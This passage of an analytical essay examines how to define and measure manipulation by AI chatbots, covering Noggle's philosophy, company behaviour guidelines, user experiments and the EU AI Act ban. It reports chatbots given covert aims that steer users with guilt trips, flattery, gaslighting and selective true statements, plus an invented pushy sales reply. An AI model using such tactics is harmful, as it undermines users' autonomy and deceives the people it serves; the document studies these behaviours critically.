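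On this account, whether an appeal to a heuristic is manipulative depends on what the person making it believes. Officials who choose a frightening picture because they think smoking deserves that much fear are not manipulating smokers, even if the picture works by being vivid. A salesman who used an equally vivid picture to exaggerate a danger he knew to be tiny would be manipulating his customers. A surgeon can put the survival rate first without manipulating her patient if she thinks this will give the patient a truer sense of the risk.

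Sincerity matters a great deal in Noggle's 1996 account. In the 1964 US election, Lyndon Johnson's campaign broadcast an advertisement in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, with a voiceover insinuating that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle mentions the advertisement as a problem for the view that manipulation is always deceptive, because many people call it manipulation but it is hard to see how an appeal to fear is deceptive. On his 1996 account, the campaign's staff weren't manipulating anyone if they truly thought that voters should be that afraid of Goldwater.

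The account also has trouble with pressure, because nagging and peer pressure needn't cause a false belief or an unfitting emotion. By 2020 Noggle had extended the account into a "Mistake Account", and his 2025 version covers influence that works through weakness of will, or acting against one's better judgement. This fits a companion app user who thinks she ought to go to bed but stays because of a guilt trip. It fits less well if she reasonably decides that ten more minutes of chat will be less unpleasant than an evening of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether weakness of will convincingly explains how pressure works.

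### Bigots and egoists

Werner objects that Noggle's account excuses people with terrible standards. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from a group he considers inferior. The principal wants her to feel afraid, and sincerely believes that fear is ideal for her because it reminds her of her place. On Noggle's account, he isn't manipulating her.

A more extreme character, Egon, values only the satisfaction of his own desires and is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Under the account, Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions without manipulating them, because he is always moving them towards what he thinks is ideal for them. When he lapses and treats someone honestly or kindly, he believes he is leading that person astray, so his kindness counts as manipulation. Werner regards cases like this as the strongest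 evidence that the account conflicts with our intuitions.

To reply that Egon's beliefs are really about what is good for Egon, we would have to judge whether they are at least plausible as beliefs about what is good for other people. Noggle's account was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. Well-meaning people who try to influence others have a similar problem. Suppose a woman wants to avoid manipulating her brother. She could ask what she would consider ideal in his position with her own values, but this may have little to do with what is good for him. If she asks what she would consider ideal with all his values, she is no longer using her own standards. Werner argues that Noggle's account gives her no way to decide where to settle between these extremes.

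The alternatives have problems too. If the target's standards counted, preying on a person who already feels guilty about everything would not be manipulation. If only objective standards counted, a friend could be manipulating another just by moving her towards an attitude that both of them, after careful thought, sincerely consider right. Werner finds mixed accounts such as Barnhill's more promising, though more complicated.

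### Chatbots without standards

A chatbot may have no standards for what its users should believe or feel. A companion app trained only to prolong conversations, for example, has no standard for when guilt is fitting, so it can't make users feel guilt that violates its own standard. Taken literally, Noggle's account implies that the app never manipulates anyone.

Treating the app's reward as its standard doesn't help. The app would then be in the same position as Egon, because its ideal user would be one who keeps talking, and a guilt trip moves her towards that ideal.

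The company's standards are a better candidate. Its employees would presumably agree that nobody should feel guilty about closing an app, so the guilt trip is manipulative by those standards. But employees may disagree or never have considered the question, and a company can come to believe whatever suits its business.

In 2018 Noggle suggested using the influencer's own standards to decide whether an individual is guilty of acting manipulatively, and said objective standards might be better for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner objects that "manipulative" would then mean different things in the two cases. This objection seems less serious for chatbots, because an auditor doesn't need to blame the software, and a company that decides how its chatbot talks to millions of people is making something like public policy. The auditor would still need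 objective standards, though, and Noggle doubted that any exist for emotions.

### Written rules for assistants

Companies can avoid part of this problem by writing down the standards they want their chatbots to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, allows Claude to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may also appeal to people's emotions or self-interest, but only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not bribe people into believing something or use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

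This is close to Noggle's account, except that an emotional appeal must be accurate, not just sincere, so Egon would fail. A separate rule forbids creating false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis, and would rule out the talk of plane crashes. Claude also has a separate duty to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, partly because one system that talks with so many people could make their views more alike. But Anthropic also sums up manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". The word "illegitimate" makes this definition moralized, and the list of permitted means gives more practical guidance.

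One of the hard cases in the constitution concerns a pet owner whose animal has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time. The owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have saved the animal, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared. This reply chooses what to emphasise partly for its effect on the owner's feelings, which Anthropic allows because the aim is to be compassionate without deceiving. The reply fails if its true statements lead the owner to believe that the illness was untreatable.

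Anthropic adopts a different standard for users who keep coming back. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and acceptable reliance is the kind a user would endorse on reflection. This would rule out most replies that try to make users feel guilty for leaving to go to bed.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for how its models behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines. OpenAI wants its models to help people make their own best decisions, which includes being objective by default and not "steering users with an agenda".

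That phrase concerns a reply's aim more than how it persuades. A chatbot could frighten someone out of all proportion without having an agenda, or pursue an agenda by giving good arguments. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also told models not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views, according to the blogger thezvi's list of its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That rule covers helping one person manipulate others. Anthropic deals with such requests under its rules about harm, because its honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude can write a one-sided essay on request without breaking the honesty rules.

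### One reply in three versions

An invented example brings out the differences. A user asks an assistant whether she should back up her laptop, and the company running the assistant sells a backup service. Suppose that 2 in 100 such laptops lose their files each year, that hers holds the only copy of ten years of family photos, and that she owns a spare drive. The assistant could give any of these replies, all of them true:

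- *Plain.* "About 2 in 100 laptops like yours lose their files each year, and you have no other copy of your photos. I'd back them up. You could use our service or your spare drive."
- *Vivid.* "Imagine opening your laptop tomorrow and finding ten years of photos gone. That happens to about 2 in 100 laptops like yours each year, and you have no other copy. You could use our service or your spare drive."
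- *Pressing.* "Last week a woman lost every photo of her late mother. A father lost his daughter's first steps. Both wish they had used our service. Do you want to be the one who has to tell your family?"

The plain reply is acceptable under nearly every definition of manipulation. It counts as manipulation only if we drop the third clause of El-Sayed and colleagues' definition and read "exploit" broadly. The reply would then exploit a bias, because people tend to favour the first option and it mentions the company's service before the spare drive.

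The pressing reply fails almost every test. It treats isolated incidents as typical, leaves out both the actual risk and the free alternative, and makes the user feel guilty in advance. The constitution would rule it out for the selective emphasis alone, and the reply also plainly steers the user with an agenda. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers it if the assistant receives reward for sales. Noggle's account is the exception, because it depends on what the people behind the assistant think. If the company's founder once lost all her own photos and sincerely thinks everybody should be terrified of losing theirs, the fear she causes is not manipulative. Leaving out the spare drive would still be manipulative if she thinks customers ought to know about it.

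The vivid reply is harder to classify. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the picture of an empty laptop bypasses the user's deliberation or prompts it. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, it depends on the third clause, which the reply probably passes because she has the figure and both options in front of her. OpenAI's preference for objectivity seems to favour the plain reply, though a developer might be able to change that default.

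The constitution allows the vivid reply if its appeal to fear is accurate and relevant. The appeal is clearly relevant, but its accuracy depends on how much fear a 2% chance of losing irreplaceable photos deserves, which can't be settled with data about laptops. The same reply may also give a careless user a needed jolt but keep an anxious one awake. In its advice on risky requests, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. A developer could use that exercise here, but she would still have to decide how much lost sleep is acceptable to save some users' photos.

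## What experiments on chatbots and users can tell apart

An auditor who has chosen a definition of manipulation still needs evidence that a particular chatbot's behavior meets it. Several research groups have looked for such evidence by having hundreds or thousands of people talk to chatbots. They mostly measure how far people's beliefs or choices move compared with a control group's, and how often human raters or another language model find manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, in the chatbot's replies.

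Ordinary influence also changes beliefs, so whether a change in belief is evidence of manipulation depends largely on what the control group experienced. Counting cues of manipulation is useful only if raters can recognise manipulation without also flagging ordinary replies.

### What the control groups saw

The largest of these projects, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, included nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges and rated it again. The model had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For one group, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues, and for another, it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.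 Instead of talking to a chatbot, the control group read six cards that favoured one side.

The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side crossed over.

| | Public policy | Investments | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with instructions to use manipulative cues | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Chatbot with instructions not to deceive | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| One-sided cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |

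The cards alone changed many people's minds. On supplements, they were even better than the chatbot instructed not to deceive at strengthening people's existing preferences (58% against 50%).

A chatbot, unlike a card, can answer questions and explain what a reader didn't follow, which the researchers suggest may be why the chatbots did so well on investments. The gap between the chatbots and the cards on policy and investments therefore doesn't measure manipulation. As in the feed-ranking experiments, the size of the effect depends on what it is measured against.

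The results also don't show how far honest information would have moved people, because the cards were selective and the chatbot told not to deceive still hid its goal. That chatbot came closest to honest persuasion in the study, and on policy and investments it changed nearly as many minds as the one told to manipulate.

De Freitas and colleagues used a different kind of control group to test whether the farewells they had found in companion apps keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie wished the control group a calm and peaceful day. Each of the other participants got one of five manipulative replies. Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

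People in the control group stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. Those who got a complaint from Jessie that they were leaving already stayed for 43 seconds and sent 0.98 messages. The most effective reply was a teaser about one more thing Jessie had to say before they went. People who got it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages.

All five replies clearly beat the control, but the control reply ended the conversation while the others invited an answer. No group got an honest reason to stay, such as a reminder from Jessie that the user had asked for a recipe and not yet received it. Such a reminder could have kept people as long as the teaser did, and counting messages would not have shown which of the two was manipulative.

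### The same tactics with a good aim

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) varied the aim of the influence and kept the tactics the same. They classify influence in two stages, judging first whether it is manipulation and then whether it is wrong. In the first stage, they consider how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits emotional, social or cognitive weaknesses, and how closely it targets the individual. In the second, they consider whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is and whether she could undo the result. A descriptive definition needs this order, although they already describe manipulation as undermining autonomy in the first stage.

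In one experiment, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, privacy or relationships. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In four of the six groups, the model steered them towards a hidden aim. At each turn it could use one of three tactics, which the software drew at random from a list of 17 that included flattery, guilt and gaslighting.

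The hidden aim was harmful in two of these groups and prosocial in two others. For example, the model might encourage a lonely user to rely on the chatbot (harmful) or to seek support from other people (prosocial). The remaining two groups talked to an assistant instructed to give balanced pros and cons. In half the groups, the model also had a personal profile of the user.

The table gives the average change in belief, in points. For the groups with a hidden aim, a positive number means movement towards that aim.

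| | With a profile | Without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| Prosocial hidden aim | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Balanced assistant | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Under the scheme's first stage, the prosocial conversations also counted as manipulation, because the model hid its aim and had the same tactics available. But they didn't move people towards that aim, so a test based on belief change would have missed them. Shen and colleagues suggest that people may already have held the prosocial views, leaving little room for change. If so, the contrast does not show that manipulation works better for a bad cause.

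The paper also pools the four groups with hidden aims and reports an average shift of 5.83 points, against 1.44 for the balanced assistants. It concludes that hidden incentives reliably steer people in the intended direction. But the separate results average about 5.8 only if movement *away* from the prosocial aims is counted as positive. With the signs in the table, the average is about 4.2, and all of it comes from the harmful aims.

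The balanced assistant is the best control used in any of these experiments, because people had the same kind of conversation without the hidden aim. The comparison is good evidence that the harmful aims made a difference, but weaker evidence about the tactics, because no group talked to a model that argued openly and honestly for the same conclusion.

Even the balanced assistant may have had a small influence. Without a profile, it moved people by 3.5 points, which was statistically significant on one test and narrowly missed significance on another. Individual changes also varied about as much after balanced conversations as after manipulative ones, with a standard deviation of 20 to 24 points in every group. A 20-point rise in one user's rating is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot manipulated her, and the effect of the harmful aims shows up only in the average for a large group.

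### Do manipulative replies work better?

If manipulative cues caused the changes in belief, chatbots that used more of them should change more minds. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this by having a language model look for eight cues, drawn from the list of mechanisms by El-Sayed and colleagues. In the conversations about public policy, it found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other, but the difference in the share of people who changed sides (49% against 46%) was not statistically significant.

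The results for the other topics are less clear. On supplements, the chatbot told to manipulate changed significantly more minds than the other one. On investments, it did better at strengthening existing preferences but not at reversing them. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, though, so it is unknown how many extra cues accompanied these differences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* concludes that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict success.

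People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A chatbot may also appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make such appeals look less effective than they are.

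The companion experiment shows that a cue may not work the way its name suggests. The companion, Jessie, told one group that she existed solely for them and needed them. They stayed longer than the control group, but their ratings of their own guilt did not explain the difference. Enjoyment did not explain the longer stays for any of Jessie's replies. Anger explained some of the extra messages, and curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the users' replies were polite.

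So people seem to have stayed partly out of politeness or irritation. The researchers acknowledge that guilt may matter more after months with the same companion than after 15 minutes. But the result complicates attempts to identify manipulation by its psychological mechanism, because a rater who labels a reply "appeal to guilt" is describing its wording, which may affect users in some other way.

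Shen and colleagues found that earlier methods of detecting manipulation in text did not correlate well with how far people's beliefs actually moved. Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating from the conversation, and their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models were also given each person's starting rating, which shows how much room there was to move. Even perfect predictions of influence would not show which influence was manipulative.

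Users' own impressions are not much help either. In the policy conversations, people rated the chatbot instructed to manipulate 3.50 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and the other chatbot 3.70. In the companion experiment, only 4% of the replies the researchers read were negative after the teaser, compared with 33% after Jessie pretended to grab the user by the arm. A company that relied on complaints would remove the grabbing and keep the teaser, even though the teaser kept people chatting longer.

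### Rater agreement and false alarms

Researchers usually report agreement between raters with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

The two raters in the audit of companion apps agreed very closely, with an alpha between 0.91 and 1 for every app. But they were authors of the study who had drawn up the categories after reading the replies, and each item they rated was a single short farewell. Their agreement shows that the categories are easy to apply, but a reply could fit a category without being manipulative. For example, one category covers pressing the user to answer by asking questions, and a friend who asked "Will you be around tomorrow?" might come close to that.

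The raters found no manipulation in 200 farewells on Flourish, a wellness app, which was the closest the study came to a check on harmless replies. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37% for the other five apps. With Flourish included, the figure is 374 of 1,200 farewells, or 31%.

Agreement is lower for whole conversations. Two trained annotators rated a small sample from the Hidden Puppet Master experiment, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.80 on how far the chatbot pursued a hidden aim, 0.61 on how manipulative it was and 0.47 on which tactic it used. People may therefore find a hidden aim easier to recognise than a tactic, which would favour defining manipulation by the chatbot's aims rather than by the biases it exploits. But the ratings of aims and manipulativeness covered only 17 conversations.

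*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports similar trouble. Agreement between two of its authors, who each labelled 100 chatbot replies, was only 0.35 to 0.49 (kappa). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (kappa 0.01 to 0.11), and the team stopped trying to detect manipulation from the text alone.

Google DeepMind's automated judge did much better on easy examples than on hard ones. It classified about 95% of the easy examples correctly, and its other scores imply that it flagged roughly 5% of the replies that experts considered free of the cue. The hard examples were mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge agreed with human raters on only 57% of these, and the raters rejected about 30% of its flags. When experts reviewed a few of the hard examples, their agreement with the judge was only slightly above chance (an alpha of 0.15), and their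 agreement with lay raters was slightly below chance (−0.05).

The definitions of the cues help explain this. An appeal to fear must stimulate "excessive" negative emotion, and scapegoating means laying blame "unfairly". As with Noggle's account, a rater therefore has to judge how much fear something like police use of facial recognition deserves.

A separate test with simulated users gives some idea of how often the judge raises false alarms. The judge flagged 1.9% of replies from a chatbot instructed only to help the user reach a decision, 22.3% from one with a covert goal, and 64.5% from one instructed to manipulate. Even if every flag on the helpful chatbot was a mistake, the false-alarm rate in those conversations was below 2%.

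That rate is fine for comparing chatbots, but it could be too high for policing single replies. Suppose one in 100 replies from an ordinary assistant is manipulative, and the judge catches all of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 10,000 replies, it would flag 100 manipulative ones and 198 harmless ones, so about two out of three flags would be wrong.

### What a warning changes

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests whether exposing manipulation weakens it. All 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface showed 238 of them a warning and began labelling the chatbot's tactics. They could also read an explanation of each tactic and the aim it might serve. The control group talked to the same chatbot without the warning, labels or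 explanations.

The control group moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, and the group with warnings moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. This gives some support to the view that manipulation depends on hidden influence, because the chatbot lost most of its effect once users could see what it was doing.

No group received warnings about an honest chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people used the labels to separate good advice from bad or stopped trusting anything the chatbot wrote. If people also ignored sound advice about saving money, the warnings would protect users from manipulation but make the assistant much less useful. The labels were also unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

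The study also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot without warnings, so it is hard to tell how much of the 15.3 points was due to manipulation. The researchers used statements that had produced especially large shifts in the earlier experiment, and offered each person topics on which her initial belief and confidence were low. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing has happened in between. That would affect both groups equally, so it doesn't undermine the difference between them, but it could inflate the total for each.

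### A fairer comparison

Measuring belief change can show that a conversation influenced people, in which direction, and by how much on average, compared with one particular alternative. To show what manipulation adds, an experiment should keep the conversation's aim and format the same and vary only the means of influence.

For example, an experiment could have several chatbots try to persuade people to take the train instead of flying. One would argue openly for the train with accurate figures on safety, cost and emissions. Another would cite a one-sided selection of real plane crashes. A third could cite the same crashes but disclose what it had left out, and a fourth could make people feel guilty about flying. A balanced assistant would provide a baseline for how much people's views change without any attempt at persuasion.

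The honest chatbot might well change as many minds as the one that tells crash stories. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which persuasion depended more on how many facts a chatbot gave than on personalisation. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. This is the right kind of comparison, though falsehoods are easier to identify than a misleading selection of true facts.

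Researchers could then measure both whether people's beliefs had changed and whether they had become more accurate, since only the crash stories should leave someone overestimating the danger of flying. They could also tell everyone what their chatbot had left out and ask for their views again. A belief that rested on selected stories should weaken more than one that rested on a fair account. The DISARM researchers revealed the hidden aim at the end, but then asked people to rate the advice again, not the belief.

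This follow-up would work less well for guilt, because disclosure may not remove it. Researchers could instead ask users who stayed longer with a companion chatbot whether they had wanted to, and compare their answers with those of users who had been given an honest reason to stay.

Raters should score the replies from every group without knowing which chatbot wrote them. This would show how often raters call honest persuasion manipulative, which none of these studies measured with real users. Somebody would still have to write the instructions for the honest chatbot and decide whether it may mention a crash.

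## The EU ban on manipulative AI, with and without its harm condition

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies only if a system does significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the ban requires

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording, which has four main elements:

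1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. As a result, the person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

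The clause on informed decisions is a channel test because it concerns how the system changed the person's behaviour. The clause on what the person would otherwise have decided is a baseline test.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal for the ban covered only subliminal techniques, and only if the system was meant to change behaviour. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as unintended effects.

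The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how to read these terms. Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, work outside a person's awareness. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit biases or other weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

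The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines say that a system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because people rate them highly. The ban can therefore cover the companion chatbot that picked up guilt trips from human writing, which several other definitions struggle to cover. But the guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions, and they don't explain how to tell an incidental habit from a learned technique.

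The baseline is less settled, because the guidelines use three in different places. They compare the person's decision with what she would have done without the manipulative technique, without any contact with the AI system or its deceptive content, or with full awareness of the influences on her. Suppose a user of a companion app knows it is guilt-tripping her but stays ten minutes longer because of it. By the first standard the guilt trip changed her decision, since she would have left without it, but by the third it may not have, since she was already aware of it.

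Regulators can apply any of these baselines without a control group. The European Commission borrows from consumer law, which requires only that a practice be likely to change the decision of an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant. Courts and authorities judge for themselves how such a person would typically react. For highly personalised manipulation, they may consider a particular individual instead.

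### The six cases without the harm condition

The table gives a rough reading of how the six test cases would fare if the EU deleted only the fourth element, assuming that an AI system chose the picture for the smoking warning.

| | Forbidden technique | Impairs an informed decision | Changes a decision | Banned without the harm condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather assistant | No | No | Yes | No |
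| Maths tutor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Smoking warning | Arguably | Probably not | Yes, if the smoker quits | Probably not |
| Narrowing video feed | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Guilt-tripping companion | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Plane-crash chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The baseline test alone would cover nearly every system, since each can change what someone does. Distinguishing manipulation from ordinary influence therefore depends mostly on the other two tests.

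The plane-crash chatbot is the clearest case. Its statements are true, but the guidelines note that accurate information can still be misleading under EU consumer law if its presentation distorts a decision.

The video feed probably fails because, under the guidelines, making an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. A viewer who doesn't know that the feed is narrowing her tastes lacks that understanding. But few people have it about any recommender, so without the harm condition, a harmless feed would escape the ban only if its techniques were not manipulative.

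It is harder to tell whether the ban covers the companion. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the ban, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. The companion's user notices the guilt trip, but she may be able to resist it, since many users in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues simply repeated that they were leaving. She also has all the information she needs. The guidelines slightly strengthen the case for covering the companion, because they describe the impaired ability as the ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions", but they also exclude minor influence, which might include a ten-minute delay.

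The shortened ban would therefore sort the six cases fairly well. With the harm condition restored, it would probably prohibit none of them as described, because ten lost minutes, a cancelled flight and narrower tastes in videos are not significant harm.

### The same technique, with different results

Two health chatbots in the European Commission's guidelines show what the harm condition does. One uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and stop smoking. It is legal because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The other is meant to give advice on exercise and well-being, but exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if this chatbot can reasonably be expected to cause heart attacks or other serious health problems and the company has not taken suitable precautions,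 even if the company wanted only to help.

By most descriptive definitions, the chatbot for smokers is at least as manipulative as the other one, but the law treats them differently because of what happens to their users.

The guidelines divide companion apps in a similar way. A companion with humanlike features that make it more engaging is legal if it is unlikely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. A companion that uses emotional cues to make people dependent may fall under the ban if this is likely to lead to suicidal behaviour.

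### Where lawful persuasion ends

The guidelines also give criteria other than harm for distinguishing manipulation from lawful persuasion. An AI system that persuades lawfully may appeal to both reason and emotion, but it gives people relevant and accurate information, explains its purpose and how it works, and leaves them able to choose. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

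In one pair of examples, a system that makes personalised recommendations with a transparent algorithm and user controls is persuading people, while one that steers them with imperceptible images is manipulating them. In another, a company is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support, but manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

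The two systems in the second pair differ in two ways, because the hidden one is also bad for customers. A secret system that used the same inferences to offer sad customers a discount would better test whether secrecy matters on its own. The European Commission says manipulation "often" benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. This brings harm into the description of manipulation before the separate harm condition applies.

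Consent can also change the result. The guidelines say that a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it operates transparently and its users freely agree to the techniques. The user wouldn't notice each stimulus, but she would know about the method and have chosen it. This sensibly allows for people who ask to be influenced, though it works less well when a system has already shaped the user's wish to consent.

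Compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, also counts as evidence of lawful persuasion. This can help a company's legal defence, but it shows little about how a chatbot changed someone's mind. A chatbot could handle personal data lawfully and still frighten its user with a misleading selection of plane crashes.

### Attempts to define the terms

The Act doesn't define its three kinds of technique. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed definitions in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* while the law was still a draft. For subliminal techniques, they recommend a broad definition by Bermúdez and colleagues, which covers influence if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Since few people know how a recommender works, this definition could cover most recommenders. Bermúdez and colleagues therefore also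 check first whether the technique significantly reduces people's capacity to act on their values, and then whether it raises the risk of harm.

To identify purposefully manipulative techniques, Franklin and colleagues combine incentives, intent and covertness, three of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues describe. Under their test of intent, taken from Ashton, a system aims at an outcome through an action if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that the action will lead to it, and gains from it. This test is harder to meet than the guidelines' standard, because a companion that imitates human guilt trips but gains nothing from them would not count as purposefully manipulative. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that covertness is an imperfect proxy for manipulation.

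Their definition of deception requires an intentional act that creates a false impression of the system's goals, capabilities, operations or effects. The plane-crash chatbot would meet this part by hiding its goal. But the definition also requires that significant harm be likely. If the EU removed the harm condition from the ban and adopted this definition, deceptive techniques would still be banned only when significant harm was likely.

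They define an informed decision by four requirements: full comprehension, accurate and sufficient information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under the last requirement, every use of a forbidden technique automatically impairs an informed decision, so the channel test adds nothing to the first element.

Franklin and colleagues make a stronger case for protecting preferences as well as behaviour. A law about behaviour could miss a system that distorts what someone wants now but changes what she does only much later. The final text refers to behaviour. The guidelines partly close the gap by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but the ban still requires a changed decision, so it applies more easily to a chatbot that talks someone out of a flight than to a feed that gradually changes what someone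 enjoys.

### Small harms that add up

A chatbot can also do serious harm through conversations that each seem insignificant. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes how a therapy chatbot might, contrary to its stated purpose, reinforce a user's low mood over weeks, months or years, even if nobody intends it to.

On paper, the Act covers such cases. It recognises harm that accumulates over time, and the guidelines tell authorities to consider how long harm lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But *Manipulation and the AI Act* doubts the ban will prevent this kind of harm.

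Proving a violation is likely to be one difficulty, because an authority must show a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The European Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed because of events elsewhere in her life. If a person turned to a therapy chatbot because she was already unhappy, it could be very hard to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else.

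Small harms to many people are another problem. Suppose a companion app makes a million users stay ten minutes longer one evening. Together they lose more than 160,000 hours, but none of them suffers significant harm. The guidelines treat scale as relevant but always require the effects on individuals to be material and significant. The ban is therefore better suited to harm that builds up in one person than to the effects on whole populations that worry Benn and Lazar.

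Labels may not solve either problem. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) reports that from August 2026 new rules require telling people when they are dealing with AI, partly to reduce manipulation. But *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, and cites evidence that labels may deepen their trust in it.

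### For and against the threshold

The best argument for the harm condition is that some useful services manipulate people on purpose. For example, companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to teach them to recognise real ones. According to the European Commission, an AI system that does this may exploit people's biases without their awareness and distort their behaviour, but it is legal because the effect is temporary and does no significant harm. Without the harm condition, these exercises could be illegal. Asking for consent before each email would spoil the exercise, and a list of permitted purposes would require legislators to predict every good use of manipulation.

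The penalties are another reason for caution. The guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. A company may reasonably want to know that a slightly pushy goodbye message won't bring a fine of 7% of its turnover.

However, the threshold also protects manipulation whose harm is minor, slow or hard to prove. A company could keep using an effective guilt trip for years while researchers debated whether it damaged anyone's health. Damage to autonomy probably doesn't count as significant harm by itself, since the European Commission describes significant harm in terms of physical and psychological health and financial interests. So although the Act aims to protect autonomy, this ban usually helps a user only if the manipulation also harms her in some other way.

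Other laws fill part of the gap. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Services Act restricts manipulative design on online platforms. Consumer law might therefore cover a pushy companion app even if the AI Act doesn't. Because consumer law concerns commercial practices, it would help less if a campaign group with nothing to sell ran the plane-crash chatbot.

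A harm condition is easier to defend for a rule that can force a product off the market than for one that only makes a company rewrite a message. Taken together, EU laws roughly follow this principle, but they protect people better as customers than as voters or friends.

### The ban in 2026

Little is known about how the ban works in practice. Another part of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from early 2026, reports that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. It says enforcement began in August 2025, whereas the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives the start date as August 2026.

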